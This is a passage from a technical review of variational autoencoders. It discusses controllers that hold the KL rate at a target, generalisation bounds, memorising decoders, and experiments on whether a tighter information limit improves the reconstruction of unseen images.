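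The first, proportional term lies between 0 and K_p. The second term, a sum over past errors, grows while the rate is too high, shrinks while the rate is too low, and stops changing only when the error is zero. If β reaches a limit of its permitted range, the controller stops adding to the sum, because otherwise a large accumulated error would have to be cancelled before β could move back.

Shao and colleagues show in the extended paper that the integral term alone is the multiplier update from the trace, with K_i as the step size. The settings suggest that the rest of the controller adds little. K_p was 0.01, so the proportional term could add at most 0.01 to β, which ended at around 1.8 in the experiments on simple shapes. Shao and colleagues nevertheless report that the multiplier method settled away from its target on CIFAR-10 and the controller did not. An integral update keeps changing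 while there is an error, so slow convergence is a more likely cause than a flaw in the multiplier method itself. On CelebA the two methods were nearly equal, with ELBOs of −469.1 and −468.9.

The controller can only reach rates that some permitted β produces. For disentangling, where each coordinate should follow one factor, the papers set β_min to 1, so C cannot exceed the rate of an ordinary VAE. For images, they let β vary between 0 and 1, which allows only rates at least that high. On CelebA, when C was set to the ordinary VAE's rate of 170 nats, β converged to 1 as expected and the reconstruction error matched the ordinary VAE's. Raising C to 200 nats improved the FID from 58.8 to 55.2.

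Controllers are most useful where the rate tends to collapse to zero, as often happens in language models with a strong decoder. A common remedy is to raise β from 0 to 1 on a fixed schedule, regardless of the rate. On a standard set of newspaper sentences, Shao and colleagues found that the rate still collapsed under such a schedule, whether β rose over 20,000 steps or 50,000. Repeating the schedule in cycles prevented the collapse but left the rate fluctuating, while the controller held it at 1.5 or 3 nats. They also report that dialogue models trained with the controller gave more varied replies and predicted words better. However, those models had rates of 25 and 35 nats, compared with 17 and 21.5 for the others, so the higher rate may explain the gain.

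The extended paper goes further and argues that a somewhat higher target can improve the ELBO itself. If K is the rate of the ordinary VAE, the paper recommends raising it by d nats, where

0 ≤ d ≤ 2 + 2√(2K + 1)

For the 118 nats on CIFAR-10, this allows up to 32.8 nats more. The derivation only limits how much the reconstruction can improve, so it can rule out a larger d but does not show that a d within the range will help. In the experiment, the ELBO did rise, from −372.1 to −365.2 at 145 nats. Training with β = 1 maximises the ELBO directly, so the ordinary run must have stopped short of the best ELBO its network could reach. The controller helped the optimisation reach a better solution, but this gives little evidence about the ideal rate.

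Any feedback method is vulnerable to noise in the measured rate. The controlled model reached a worse ELBO with batches of 50 images (−376.0) than with batches of 100 (−368.2), which Shao and colleagues attribute to an unsteady rate.

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *DynamicVAE*, changed the controller so that β starts very high, at 150 for the simple shapes, and comes down gradually. They average the measured rate over the last few steps and raise the target by 0.15 nats every 6,000 steps, partly along a ramp, so that the rate does not overshoot. They also worked out when such a controller is stable. Suppose the rate falls by G nats per unit of β near the target, and let a > 0 describe how quickly the rate follows a change in β. For small disturbances, the rate returns to its target if K_p and K_i are positive and

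K_p + K_i < 4(1 + a) / (aG)

8(1 + a) + 2K_p G − 8K_i (1 + a)G − ½ K_p² aG² > 0

(The paper prints the K_i term of the second condition at twice this size, which is stricter than its own equations require.) With K_p as small as 0.01, the conditions reduce to roughly K_i G < 1, so one correction must not change the rate by more than the error it responds to. At the paper's K_i of 0.005, the rate can fall by up to about 200 nats per unit of β. The MNIST model whose rate fell 6.2 nats between β = 1.0 and 1.1 had an average slope of 62 nats per unit of β, so even that collapse would be within this limit. The analysis leaves out batch noise and holds only near the target, so it can help in choosing K_i but is not a guarantee for a whole training run.

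On the simple shapes, DynamicVAE reached a target of 20 nats, ended with β below 1, and had a reconstruction error close to that of an ordinary VAE. Its disentanglement score averaged 0.478 over five runs, compared with 0.045 for the ordinary VAE and 0.405 for the Burgess penalty. Versions without the high starting β, the ramp or the averaging scored between 0.456 and 0.464. Those differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so it is unclear how much each part contributes.

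### A floor for each part, or the whole curve at once

Sometimes the worry is a code that carries too little. In 2016 Kingma, Salimans and colleagues proposed *free bits* in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*. They divide the coordinates into groups and charge each group for at least λ nats, whether it uses them or not:

D + sum over groups of max(λ, rate of the group)

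A group below λ can add information without increasing the rate penalty, so it does so whenever this reduces the distortion. The method does not require a group to reach λ, and it sets no upper limit on the total. If we add a floor of 0.5 nats per direction to the Gaussian example at β = 5, the strongest direction keeps its 1.04 nats and the other two rise from 0.35 and 0 to 0.5 each, so the code includes the weakest direction again. The total rises from 1.39 to 2.04 nats.

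The Multi-Rate VAE of Bae and colleagues, described earlier, lets the user choose a rate after training. The user can measure the network's rate at several values of β and pick the one that gives the desired number of nats. This suits a study that compares many limits, since it avoids a separate training run for each. It does not hold the rate as a multiplier does, because the user chooses β from measurements on particular data and has to measure again for new data.

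### What a held rate leaves open

Holding the rate constant does not fix the information in the code, because the aggregate KL's share of the rate can vary. Rezende and Viola measured the aggregate KL for models with a very flexible encoder. On CIFAR-10 it was 725.2 nats after training on the ELBO and 45.3 after training with GECO. On coloured digits it was 182.5 and 10.3 nats, respectively. When the aggregate KL is that large, the rate is a poor estimate of the information. Battenberg and colleagues suggest reducing the aggregate KL with more flexible distributions for the encoder or the prior.

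The limit applies to the average KL divergence across inputs. In the Gaussian example at 1.386 nats, an input at the centre of the data has a KL divergence of 0.70 nats. An input two standard deviations out along the strongest direction has 2.45 nats, and one four standard deviations out has 7.7. The multiplier allows this variation because its term is proportional to the KL divergence, so high values for some inputs can offset low values for others. The Burgess penalty allows the same variation if the absolute value is taken after averaging. If it is taken for each input before averaging, the penalty pushes every input's KL divergence towards C. Nothing enforces the limit after training, so an unusual new input can get a code whose KL divergence from the prior is much higher than C.

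The limit also doesn't determine which content the code keeps. If we used all 1.386 nats of the Gaussian example on the weakest direction, the rate would be the same, but the total error would be 5.02 instead of 1.25. Only the distortion term rules this out. The path of training can also matter. At the same target of 20 nats, ControlVAE scored 0.430 on disentanglement and DynamicVAE scored 0.478, although the ControlVAE runs varied so much that the gap may be due to chance.

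Battenberg and colleagues controlled at least part of the code's content by splitting the code into a high-level part and a low-level part, each with its own multiplier and its own limit, C_H and C_L. The high-level part can carry at most C_H nats about the recording. The low-level part, which includes everything in the high-level part, can carry at most C_H + C_L. A user can then take only the high-level code from a recording and let the model draw the remaining detail at random. In that case, C_H sets how closely the result follows the original, and C_L sets how much it varies between draws.

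## Why might a tighter limit help with new inputs, and do the arguments hold?

People give two main reasons why a tighter limit might help with new inputs. The first is that some theorems in learning theory guarantee a smaller gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data when its code carries less information. The second is a geometric argument that a tight limit makes noisy codes overlap, which pushes the model to give similar inputs nearby codes.

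Most of the theorems bound the *generalisation gap*, the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. The gap can be small even when the loss is large. A model that outputs the same grey image for every input has almost no gap, because it does about equally badly on both sets. A tighter limit improves the reconstruction of new inputs only if it narrows the gap by more than it raises the training loss.

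### Bounds for predicting a label

Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, examined how accurately one can measure I(Z;Y), the information the code carries about a label, from a limited sample. Suppose the code can take K different values and the label L. For an encoder fixed in advance and a sample of N examples, the measured value differs from the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

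(3K + 2) ln N √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2N) + ((L + 1)(K + 1) − 4) / N

The first term is the main one. It grows with the number of codes and shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a coarser code needs fewer examples. The number of labels appears only in the second term, which shrinks faster, and the number of possible inputs does not appear.

The guarantee is weak in practice, though. With 60,000 digits, ten labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.53 nats for a code with two values and 2.13 nats for a code with ten. The label carries only 2.30 nats, so the bound for ten values is almost uninformative. Another theorem covers encoders chosen using the same sample. Its bound tightens as the code depends less on the input, and reaches zero when the code does not depend on the input at all, but only because there is then no information to measure.

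If we set Y = X, L becomes the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 2⁷⁸⁴, which makes the second term enormous. Shamir and colleagues also bound the error in measuring I(X;Z), the amount of information the code carries about the input. That bound avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that a trained decoder can rebuild a new image from the code.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, bound the prediction loss itself. With information in nats, their result has the form

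gap ≤ a √[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder; training set) + b) / N] + c/√N

and holds with high probability over the choice of training set.

I(X;Z|Y) is the information the code carries about the input beyond the label. If a 10-nat code identifies one of ten equally common digits, 2.3 nats are about the label and the other 7.7 are surplus. Halving the code to 5 nats while keeping the label information would cut the surplus to 2.7.

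The next term, I(encoder; training set), measures how strongly the encoder's weights depend on its particular training examples. The term is necessary because an encoder can overfit its training set and still produce a code with little information. When the information terms stay fixed, a, b and c grow at most logarithmically with N, although c also rises with the encoder term.

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested how well these quantities predict the gap in 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation with the gap in loss was 0.71 for the surplus information alone and 0.85 when they added the encoder term. In a smaller experiment, they held the estimated I(X;Z) nearly constant across 216 networks, and the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.41.

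*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) disputes the theorem, reporting that the claimed dependence on N does not clearly follow from it and that a quantity in the proof grows exponentially with the entropy of the code given the label.

Even if the theorem holds as stated, it gives no reason to compress a code for reconstruction. In reconstruction the target Y is the input X itself, so the surplus I(X;Z|X) is zero at every rate. The bound then depends mainly on the encoder term, which the rate does not measure. A tighter limit may also loosen the bound, because it adds noise, and b grows with the randomness of the code for a given input.

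Compression does sometimes help models predict labels. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that first predict human-readable attributes and then use them to choose a label. They penalised the information the attributes carried about the image. Accuracy rose for all seven classifiers they tested on bird photographs, in one case from 70.8% to 72.7%. One classifier of everyday objects improved from 79.7% to 86.0%. Results on animal photographs were mixed, and some classifiers got worse. Their theory guarantees an advantage only when β is small enough, because the penalty also raises the training error.

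### Bounds for variational autoencoders

Researchers have adapted several of these tools to models that reconstruct their input. One is PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a randomised model's loss by its training loss plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the learned distribution and a reference distribution that does not depend on the training data.

For a VAE, whether that KL involves the rate depends on which distributions it compares. Futami and Fujisawa (2025), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, compare two earlier results. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues used distributions over the weights of the encoder and decoder, so their penalty is not the rate. Mbacke and colleagues used distributions over codes, so theirs involves the rate. According to *Variational excess risk bound for general state space models* (2023), the second result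 controls the squared reconstruction error under the true data distribution, which is the quantity we want. But it assumes that the decoder did not learn from the training data, so it does not cover the network most likely to memorise them.

Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025), in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*, let the decoder learn too. Their bound, averaged over possible training sets, is

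distance(real, generated) ≤ training error + c × average of √(KLᵢ + Mᵢ)

The left side is the distance between the distribution of real data and the distribution of images decoded from the prior. KLᵢ is the divergence of the i-th training image's code distribution from the prior, and the average of KLᵢ over the training images is the rate. Mᵢ is the information about that image in the decoder's output beyond what the code provides, which is possible because the decoder was trained on that image. The constant c depends on how widely the loss varies.

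Lowering the rate reduces KLᵢ, but the other two quantities can rise. Chen and colleagues point out that when the code carries no information, the decoder accounts for the whole gap. The sum KLᵢ + Mᵢ also can't fall below the total information that the output carries about the training image, whether through the code or the decoder's weights. The bound also concerns generated images, and a model could generate a good variety of faces but still fail to reconstruct a particular new one.

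Futami and Fujisawa come closest to the common belief. They study models whose encoder picks one entry from a learned list of K codes, and they bound the gap in reconstruction loss:

gap ≤ 2Δ √(A + B) + Δ/√N

Δ is the largest possible squared error. A is the KL divergence of the chosen codes from a reference distribution, averaged over training images, so it serves as the rate. B measures overfitting by the encoder and the code list. None of these terms includes the decoder, even though it is trained with the encoder. In an experiment on MNIST, adding a block of about 74,000 parameters to the decoder barely changed the gap.

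This bound tightens as the rate falls, but it is very loose. If the encoder uses 128 codes equally often and assigns each input to one code with certainty, A is ln 128 = 4.85 nats. The bound is then at least 4.4Δ, although the gap cannot exceed Δ. The bound is informative only if A is below a quarter of a nat. Because A is an average, it also does not shrink as the training set grows. Futami and Fujisawa therefore use a different reference distribution to derive a second bound, which approaches zero with more data.

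The test loss is at most the training loss plus the gap, so a small gap is useful only if the model fits its training data. A model with a single code (K = 1) gives every input that code and can do no better than output the average image. It has the lowest possible rate and hardly any gap, but its reconstructions are useless.

### Overlapping codes and flat decoders

Burgess and colleagues offer a more intuitive argument. At a lower rate, the distributions of codes for different images are wider or closer together, so they overlap more. A code drawn for one image may then be more typical of another, and the decoder will partly reconstruct the wrong one. This mistake adds least to the reconstruction error when the two images look alike, so a tight limit favours giving similar images neighbouring codes.

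In their example with a single blurry dot, the model with β = 1 spread the dot's two position coordinates over four coordinates of the code. Small steps through the code space usually moved the dot slightly, but at some boundaries the dot jumped, and reconstructions near them sometimes contained two dots. With β = 150, the model used two coordinates and the dot moved smoothly.

However, "similar" here means similar in pixels. Two small squares that do not overlap differ by the same number of pixels whether they are close together or at opposite ends of the image, so pixel error gives no reason to place their codes in the right order. Chains of overlapping positions can still supply the order if the training data contain them, but the argument gives no reason to expect the right order where the data have gaps.

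Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, make the link with smoothness precise. They replace the random code by its mean h(x), plus a correction for how strongly noise around that mean changes the output. Then they solve for the best noise. For Gaussian outputs with variance 1, training approximately minimises

½‖x − g(h(x))‖² + (β/2)‖h(x)‖² + (β/2) ln det(I + JᵀJ/β)

J is the decoder's Jacobian, the table of how much each output pixel changes when each code coordinate changes. Bozkurt and colleagues describe the result as a constraint on the encoder's Jacobian, but the formula contains the decoder's. The last term penalises a steep decoder. The middle term keeps codes near zero, so the model cannot avoid the penalty by spreading the codes far apart and flattening the decoder to match.

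With a single coordinate of slope j, the last term is (β/2) ln(1 + j²/β). For a slope of 1, it is 0.12 at β = 0.1, 0.35 at β = 1 and 0.48 at β = 10, and it never exceeds 0.5. For a slope of 10, the values are 0.35, 2.3 and 12.0. Raising β therefore increases the penalty most where the decoder is steep. For gentle slopes, the penalty is close to ½j², so it barely depends on β.

The derivation assumes small β because the approximation is good only when the code noise is small. But on MNIST, the formula stayed close to the true objective over a wide range of β. Kumar and Poole also trained face models using a version of the formula that takes less compute. These models' samples resembled those of a β-VAE, and both became blurrier as β rose.

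With a flat decoder, a small error in the code causes only a small change in the image. That is useful if a new image's code is near the codes of similar training images. But the penalty applies only at the codes of training images, and it doesn't constrain where the encoder puts the code of a new image.

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) worked on that second problem in *Amortized Inference Regularization*. They added noise to each image before encoding it, which forces similar images to have similar code distributions. On three small datasets, with the noise applied to half of the inference term, this lowered the negative log-likelihood of test images from 86.9 to 86.5 nats, from 110.3 to 109.3 and from 109.1 to 108.6. Limiting the size of the encoder's weights also helped. These modest but consistent gains came from smoothing the encoder, without changing β.

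### A decoder that only remembers

All of this leaves open what the decoder has learned. Suppose it is unlimited in size, so that it can choose its output separately for every code. Take a fixed encoder and N training images x₁ to x_N. At a given code z, the decoder should choose the output g that minimises

sum over n of q(z|xₙ) ‖xₙ − g‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

g(z) = sum over n of wₙ(z) xₙ, where wₙ(z) = q(z|xₙ) / sum over m of q(z|xₘ)

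Rezende and Viola show that the best output is a weighted average of the training images, where each weight is the probability that the code came from that image. β does not appear in the formula and can only change the weights, through the encoder, so the decoder stores only the training set at every β.

For example, a model might have two training images, A and B, and a code with one coordinate. If their clouds have means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the rate is 0.82 nats. At z = 1, image A has a weight of 0.9997, so the decoder returns an almost perfect copy of it. If a tighter limit moves the means to 0.5 and −0.5 and raises the standard deviation to 1, the rate falls to 0.125 nats. At z = 0.5, the decoder then outputs a mix of 62% A and 38% B. The greater overlap between the clouds has blended the two training images, but the decoder has learned nothing about images between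 them.

Whether such a blend suits a new input depends on how the images differ. If A and B show the same shape at brightness 0.2 and 0.4, an equal blend shows exactly that shape at 0.3. If they show a square in two different places, the blend shows two faint squares rather than one square halfway between them.

Blurring can lower the squared error even then. Suppose the new image is a white square of 100 pixels on black, in a place that overlaps neither memory. Returning one memory gets 200 pixels wrong, for an error of 200. An equal blend of the two has an error of 150, with 100 from the missing square and 0.25 from each of 200 half-bright pixels. A black image would have an error of 100. A tighter limit can therefore lower a memorising decoder's test error by blurring its output, even though the output still doesn't show where the square is.

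A limit also has to be quite tight before it interferes with memorising. Rezende and Viola show that an ordinary VAE with a flexible enough encoder can divide the code space into N regions of equal probability under the prior, one for each training image. Identifying a region takes ln N nats, or 11.3 nats for the 82,000 tetromino images in a training half, so a limit of 20 nats would still allow this. A standard VAE's Gaussian encoder cannot divide the space this exactly, so it needs a higher rate to keep the codes for different images distinct.

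Real decoders are finite, but some come close to this extreme. Bozkurt and colleagues found that VAEs with only three layers produced outputs close to the weighted average. When a model generalises beyond blending, the cause must be what its networks can't represent or how training proceeds, and the limit on the rate affects either of these at most indirectly.

### The Gaussian example under a shift

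A linear decoder is the opposite extreme, because it cannot store individual images and applies the same rule to every input. The earlier example had three independent directions with variances 4, 1 and 0.25 and an output noise variance of v = 0.1. It can illustrate what a tight limit does when the data change, but it is not evidence about deep networks.

For a direction with training variance s, let r = βv/s, or 1 if βv is larger than s. The model rebuilds a fraction 1 − r of an input's deviation x from the average, and the noise in the code adds some error of its own:

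average error = r² × (average of x²) + s r (1 − r)

In the third direction, β = 1 gives r = 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. On the training data, the error is 0.16 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, as before. At β = 5, r is 1, so the model always outputs the average and the error is the full variance, 0.25.

If the variance of the third direction grows from 0.25 to 4 in new data while both networks stay fixed, the looser model's error becomes 0.16 × 4 + 0.06 = 0.70 and the tight model's becomes 4.

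| Direction | β = 1, training data | β = 1, new data | β = 5, training data | β = 5, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 5.00 |

The looser model handles the change because its encoder still measures the third direction and can produce more extreme codes than it did in training. The average KL divergence for that direction rises from 0.46 to 4.96 nats. The tight model has no coordinate for that direction, so it loses the information however large the change is.

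The tight model would do better on the third direction only if that direction's variance fell below 0.071 in the new data. Below that level, the noise in the looser model's code adds more error than the code removes. Decoding the mean code instead of a random draw removes this advantage, because the error is then r²x², and r never falls as β rises. The same holds for each direction that a linear VAE estimates from a small training set, so with mean codes a tighter limit can't lower the model's squared error on any input, new or old.

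A tighter limit can help when the task is to remove part of the input rather than reconstruct all of it. Suppose the third direction is a change in lighting, and the new task is to recover the first two directions with the lighting removed. The looser model still passes on 60% of the lighting signal. When the lighting variance is 4, this adds an error of 0.36 × 4 + 0.06 = 1.50, for a total of 1.70. The tight model removes the lighting completely and has a lower total error of 1.00. At the original lighting variance of 0.25, the looser model would still have the lower error, at 0.35 against 1.00. The two errors are equal at a variance of about 2.06.

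The advantage also depends on not knowing which coordinate carries the nuisance. Someone who knew could set that coordinate to zero in the looser code and reduce the error to 0.20. If the nuisance had instead been the first direction, which has a variance of 4, both models would have kept it, and the tight one would have discarded the third direction, which the task would then need.

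## Does a tighter limit improve the reconstruction of unseen inputs?

Deep networks fall between the memorising decoder and the linear one, so only experiments can show how they respond to a tighter limit. In the largest experiment, the tetromino study, Bozkurt and colleagues trained more than 6,000 VAEs, varying β, network depth and the distance between test and training images. In most settings, lowering β improved the reconstruction of unseen images. On the tetrominoes, the main exception was a small network with sparse training data, and this exception disappeared when training stopped earlier.

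### How the study varied the difficulty

Bozkurt and colleagues compared the easy random split, called "dense" below, with three others.

| Split | Training images | Test images | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense random | 81,920 | 81,920 | Close neighbours for most test images |
| Constant volume | 16,384 | 147,456 | Fewer images over the full range, so neighbours are further apart |
| Constant density | 16,405 | 16,286 | Fewer images from a narrower range, so neighbours stay close |
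| Checkerboard | 82,021 | 81,819 | Many images, but blocks of factor combinations are missing |

The constant-volume and constant-density splits came in several sizes, starting at about 8,000 training images. The constant-volume split in the table is the main hard case, called "sparse" below. With five factors, cutting the training set to a fifth makes the typical gap between neighbours only about 38% wider, since 5 to the power 1/5 is 1.38. A small change in rotation alters the pixels most, and a small change in size least.

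The encoder and decoder each had one or three hidden layers of 512 units, and the code had ten coordinates with a standard Gaussian prior. Bozkurt and colleagues trained each combination of depths at twelve values of β from 0.001 to 5, with five random starts. Every run lasted about 257,000 steps of 128 images, which is 400 passes through the dense training set or 2,000 through the sparse one. The extra passes give a network far more opportunity to overfit the sparse set.

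The decoder treated each pixel value as a probability, a common choice that leaves no noise variance v to set. A Gaussian decoder with fixed variance gave the same pattern for one-layer networks. Three-layer networks with a Gaussian decoder had mode collapse, meaning their outputs lacked variety.

### Dense and sparse training data

| Training data | Hidden layers | Test distortion as β falls | Copies of training images |
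|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | Falls | None seen |
| Dense | 3 | Falls, and is lower than with one layer | None seen |
| Sparse | 1 | Falls, then rises somewhat | None seen |
| Sparse | 3 | Falls, then levels off | At high β |

On the dense split, training and test distortion were almost the same, so lowering β improved the reconstruction of unseen images just as it did for training images. The deeper network had both a lower rate and a lower distortion. The probability that the models assigned to test images was usually highest near β = 1, so the best β for generating images was not the best for reconstructing them.

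With one layer and sparse data, the training distortion fell steadily as β fell, but the test distortion fell and then rose. This is the U-shape expected from a regulariser, with underfitting at one end and overfitting at the other. When Bozkurt and colleagues stopped training early, the U-shape disappeared and the lowest values of β gave the lowest test distortion. Early stopping also lowered both the rate and the distortion. The penalty had been compensating for excessive training, which early stopping corrected without removing information from the code.

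The three-layer networks memorised the sparse training set at high β. When a test image was far from all the training images, some of their reconstructions looked like a training image instead of the input. No such copies were apparent at low β. The gap between training and test performance was smallest at β = 0.1, in both distortion and log-probability. The ELBO on test images was also highest at β = 0.1, even though training with β = 1 directly maximises the ELBO on the training images. At β = 0.1, the three-layer networks gave test images nearly as high a probability as the one-layer networks did.

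Depth also reversed the effect of β on the distortion gap. Raising β narrowed the gap in one-layer networks and widened it in three-layer networks. This does not contradict the theorems in the previous section, because they only put an upper limit on the gap.

One possible explanation for why a tighter limit encouraged copying is that high β spreads the codes for each training image over a broad region. Together, these regions cover most of the code space, so training fixes the decoder's output almost everywhere, and a flexible decoder can learn to return one stored image in each region. At low β, the regions are tiny, so training fixes the output only at scattered points and the network has to interpolate between them.

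Bozkurt and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they observed such a partition in a VAE trained on only 100 digits. In about 96% of the region of code space they plotted, a single training image had more than 99% of the weight in the optimal decoder's average. The real decoder's output there was close to that image.

### Distance matters more than the number of images

The sparse split has fewer training images than the dense one, and its test images are further from their nearest training images. To separate these two differences, Bozkurt and colleagues compared constant-volume and constant-density splits with about 8,000 to 56,000 training images. In the constant-volume splits, where the images covered the full range, smaller training sets increased the contrast between one-layer and three-layer networks. In the constant-density splits, the three-layer networks had almost identical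 curves at every size. The one-layer networks improved slightly with fewer images, perhaps because a narrower range leaves fewer test images near its edges.

A narrower range also gives the model less variety to encode, so these splits don't prove that distance is the cause. The checkerboard is a better test because its training images cover the full range of every factor. It has five times as many training images as the sparse split, but the two splits had similar rate-distortion curves and similar pixel distances from test images to their nearest training images. Unseen combinations were therefore about as hard to reconstruct as other unseen images at the same distance.

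The researchers also compared real decoders' reconstructions at β = 1 with the weighted average of training images that an unlimited decoder would output. They grouped the test images by their distance from the training set. In the most distant quarter, the one-layer networks' reconstructions were closer to the input than to the average on the dense, sparse and checkerboard splits. On the checkerboard split, the three-layer networks' reconstructions were closer to the average.

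Many studies use simulated images that densely cover a few factors, so they would miss these effects. Bozkurt and colleagues expect large distances to be normal in real datasets, because most of these have more factors.

### Other networks and other images

Depth mattered much more than width. At β = 1, Bozkurt and colleagues compared networks with one, two or three layers of 256, 512 or 1,024 units. Three-layer networks of every width did much worse than the shallower ones on the sparse and checkerboard splits. On the dense split, larger networks did better.

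In another experiment, the researchers trained VAEs with 50-coordinate codes on every handwritten digit except 9, then asked them to reconstruct 9s. A network with one hidden layer of 400 units produced passable 9s. With three such layers, the output usually resembled a single training image of some other digit. Across 17 architectures, the number of layers again mattered more than the number of parameters. The experiment shows that a fairly small VAE can memorise, but it did not vary β, so it provides no evidence about the effect of tightening the limit.

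Convolutional networks, which process an image in small overlapping patches, gave results closer to the three-layer pattern. With three convolutional layers, test distortion on the sparse tetrominoes fell steadily as β fell, while with one layer it rose only slightly at the lowest values of β.

Bozkurt and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and 3dShapes (computer-drawn objects in coloured rooms). With small training sets, the one-layer networks produced U-shaped curves on most of these datasets. The three-layer curves came closer to falling steadily, although some had a slight minimum.

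3dShapes was the exception, because its three-layer networks had a more pronounced minimum than its one-layer networks. An intermediate β therefore reconstructed unseen images better than the smallest β. Bozkurt and colleagues suspect that this dataset is harder because of its size and factors such as background colour. They report early stopping only for the tetrominoes, so it is unclear whether early stopping would also remove the minimum for 3dShapes.

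### Which part of the rate is responsible?

To explain these results, Bozkurt and colleagues estimated the two parts of the rate separately on the sparse split. Above β = 1, the mutual information fell as β rose, and the aggregate KL was small. Below β = 1, the mutual information stayed at its maximum of ln 16,384 = 9.7 nats because every training image had a distinct code, but the aggregate KL kept growing as β fell.

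The three-layer networks generalised better at β = 0.1 than at β = 1, although the mutual information was already at its maximum. Bozkurt and colleagues conclude that the aggregate KL affects generalisation and that reducing the mutual information usually leads to underfitting.

They then trained models that penalised only one of the two parts:

D + β × aggregate KL, or D + β × I(X;Z)

Penalising only the aggregate KL gave almost the same test curve as penalising the full rate, while penalising only the mutual information gave a very different one. This supports their diagnosis, but the aggregate KL runs used weights from 0.001 to 5 and the mutual information runs used weights from 6 to 20. The mutual information is also capped at 9.7 nats, so at a weight of 6 its penalty can add at most 6 × 9.7 = 58 nats to the loss. Once the training codes are distinct, the encoder can make them more precise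 without increasing the penalty.

Another difficulty is that both estimates describe only the training images. Suppose all the training codes are distinct, and the encoder halves a small σ in each of the ten coordinates. The rate rises by 6.9 nats. The mutual information is already at its maximum, so the whole increase counts as aggregate KL. But the code also becomes more precise for unseen images. Telling apart all 163,840 tetrominoes would take 12.0 nats, and with continuous factors there is no upper limit on the information a code could carry. Part of the estimated mismatch with the prior can therefore be useful information about unseen images.

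The experiments show that the penalty on the aggregate KL causes the result, but they don't show whether it does harm by imposing the prior's shape or by making the code less precise. Bozkurt and colleagues favour the first explanation. Data with distinct classes fit poorly into a single Gaussian. Forcing them into one places different classes side by side, so the decoder's output has to change abruptly at the boundaries.

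That is plausible for digits or clothing. The tetrominoes all have the same shape, so classes cannot be the cause there. Rotation could create a similar problem, though, because angles form a closed loop and a Gaussian has no hole in the middle for a loop to go around. Testing this would require repeating the experiments with other priors, which Bozkurt and colleagues leave to future work.

### Memorisation without a gap

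The dense split showed no visible copying and almost no gap between training and test performance. That does not rule out memorisation of individual images, as van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, demonstrated with ordinary VAEs. They define an image's memorisation score as

log p(image, if it was in the training set) − log p(image, if it was not)

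A score of 10 means that including the image in training makes it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable under the model. Retraining without each image in turn would take far too much computation. Instead, van den Burg and Williams divided the data into ten parts and trained ten models, each on nine of the parts. They did this for ten random divisions, so each image was in the training set for 90 models and left out for the other 10.

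On CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from about −180 to 900 nats, with a median of 97. An image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the median comes to only 0.03 nats per number. But the highest scores belonged to images that the model had learned individually, which included both odd-looking and ordinary ones.

The MNIST results show why the average gap between training and test loss is a poor test for memorisation. A gap opened with a learning rate of 10⁻³ but not with 10⁻⁴, yet the highest memorisation score at 10⁻⁴ was still about 80. The image with that score had a log-probability of −178 when it was left out of training and −97 when it was included. The second value is about average for images of the same digit, so including this one image in training changed it from an extreme outlier to a typical case.

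Early stopping would not fully prevent this, because at the higher learning rate the top scores were already large before the gap appeared. Comparing generated images with their nearest training images was not a reliable substitute for the score, since the results did not correlate strongly with it on CelebA.

Van den Burg and Williams did not vary β, so their study cannot show whether a tighter limit would reduce the scores. They suggest two other remedies. One is differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example during training. The other is to add a model component that gives unusual images a low probability whether or not they were in the training set.

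### Scarce data and larger models

Bozkurt and colleagues point out that their networks and datasets were simple, and that much larger models trained on natural images might behave differently. They also kept the code length, the Gaussian prior and the training method fixed. No known study has replicated their full design, but later studies test parts of the question, often while investigating something else.

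The evidence for a tighter limit is strongest when training data are scarce. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* analyses a linear VAE on data made of one signal and background noise, and measures how well the decoder recovers the signal when it generates new data. Among the values compared, β = 1.5 gave the lowest error with roughly 1 to 2.6 training examples per input dimension, while β = 1 was better with more data. As the dataset grows indefinitely, the best β approaches the variance of the noise. Nonlinear VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern in the FID of their generated images.

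Those scores concern generated images, though. For reconstruction, the linear example in the previous section gave a tighter limit no advantage with mean codes.

Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*. They trained β-VAEs, each with a 64-coordinate code, on about 450 three-dimensional brain scans of healthy people, then tested reconstruction on scans of 50 other healthy people. They also simulated signs of Alzheimer's disease in healthy scans and tried to locate them from the difference between each scan and its reconstruction. Average precision, given here as a percentage, measures how well they located these signs.

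| β | Squared error on unseen healthy scans (×10⁻³) | Average precision for simulated disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 48 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 51 |
| 30 | 1.24 | 53 |
| 50 | 1.26 | 56 |

Reconstruction error rose by about 11% from β = 1 to β = 50, several times the variation between runs. In a wider comparison, with β from 0.1 to 100 and codes of 20 to 256 coordinates, the less constrained models also reconstructed unseen healthy scans better, even though the training set was small.

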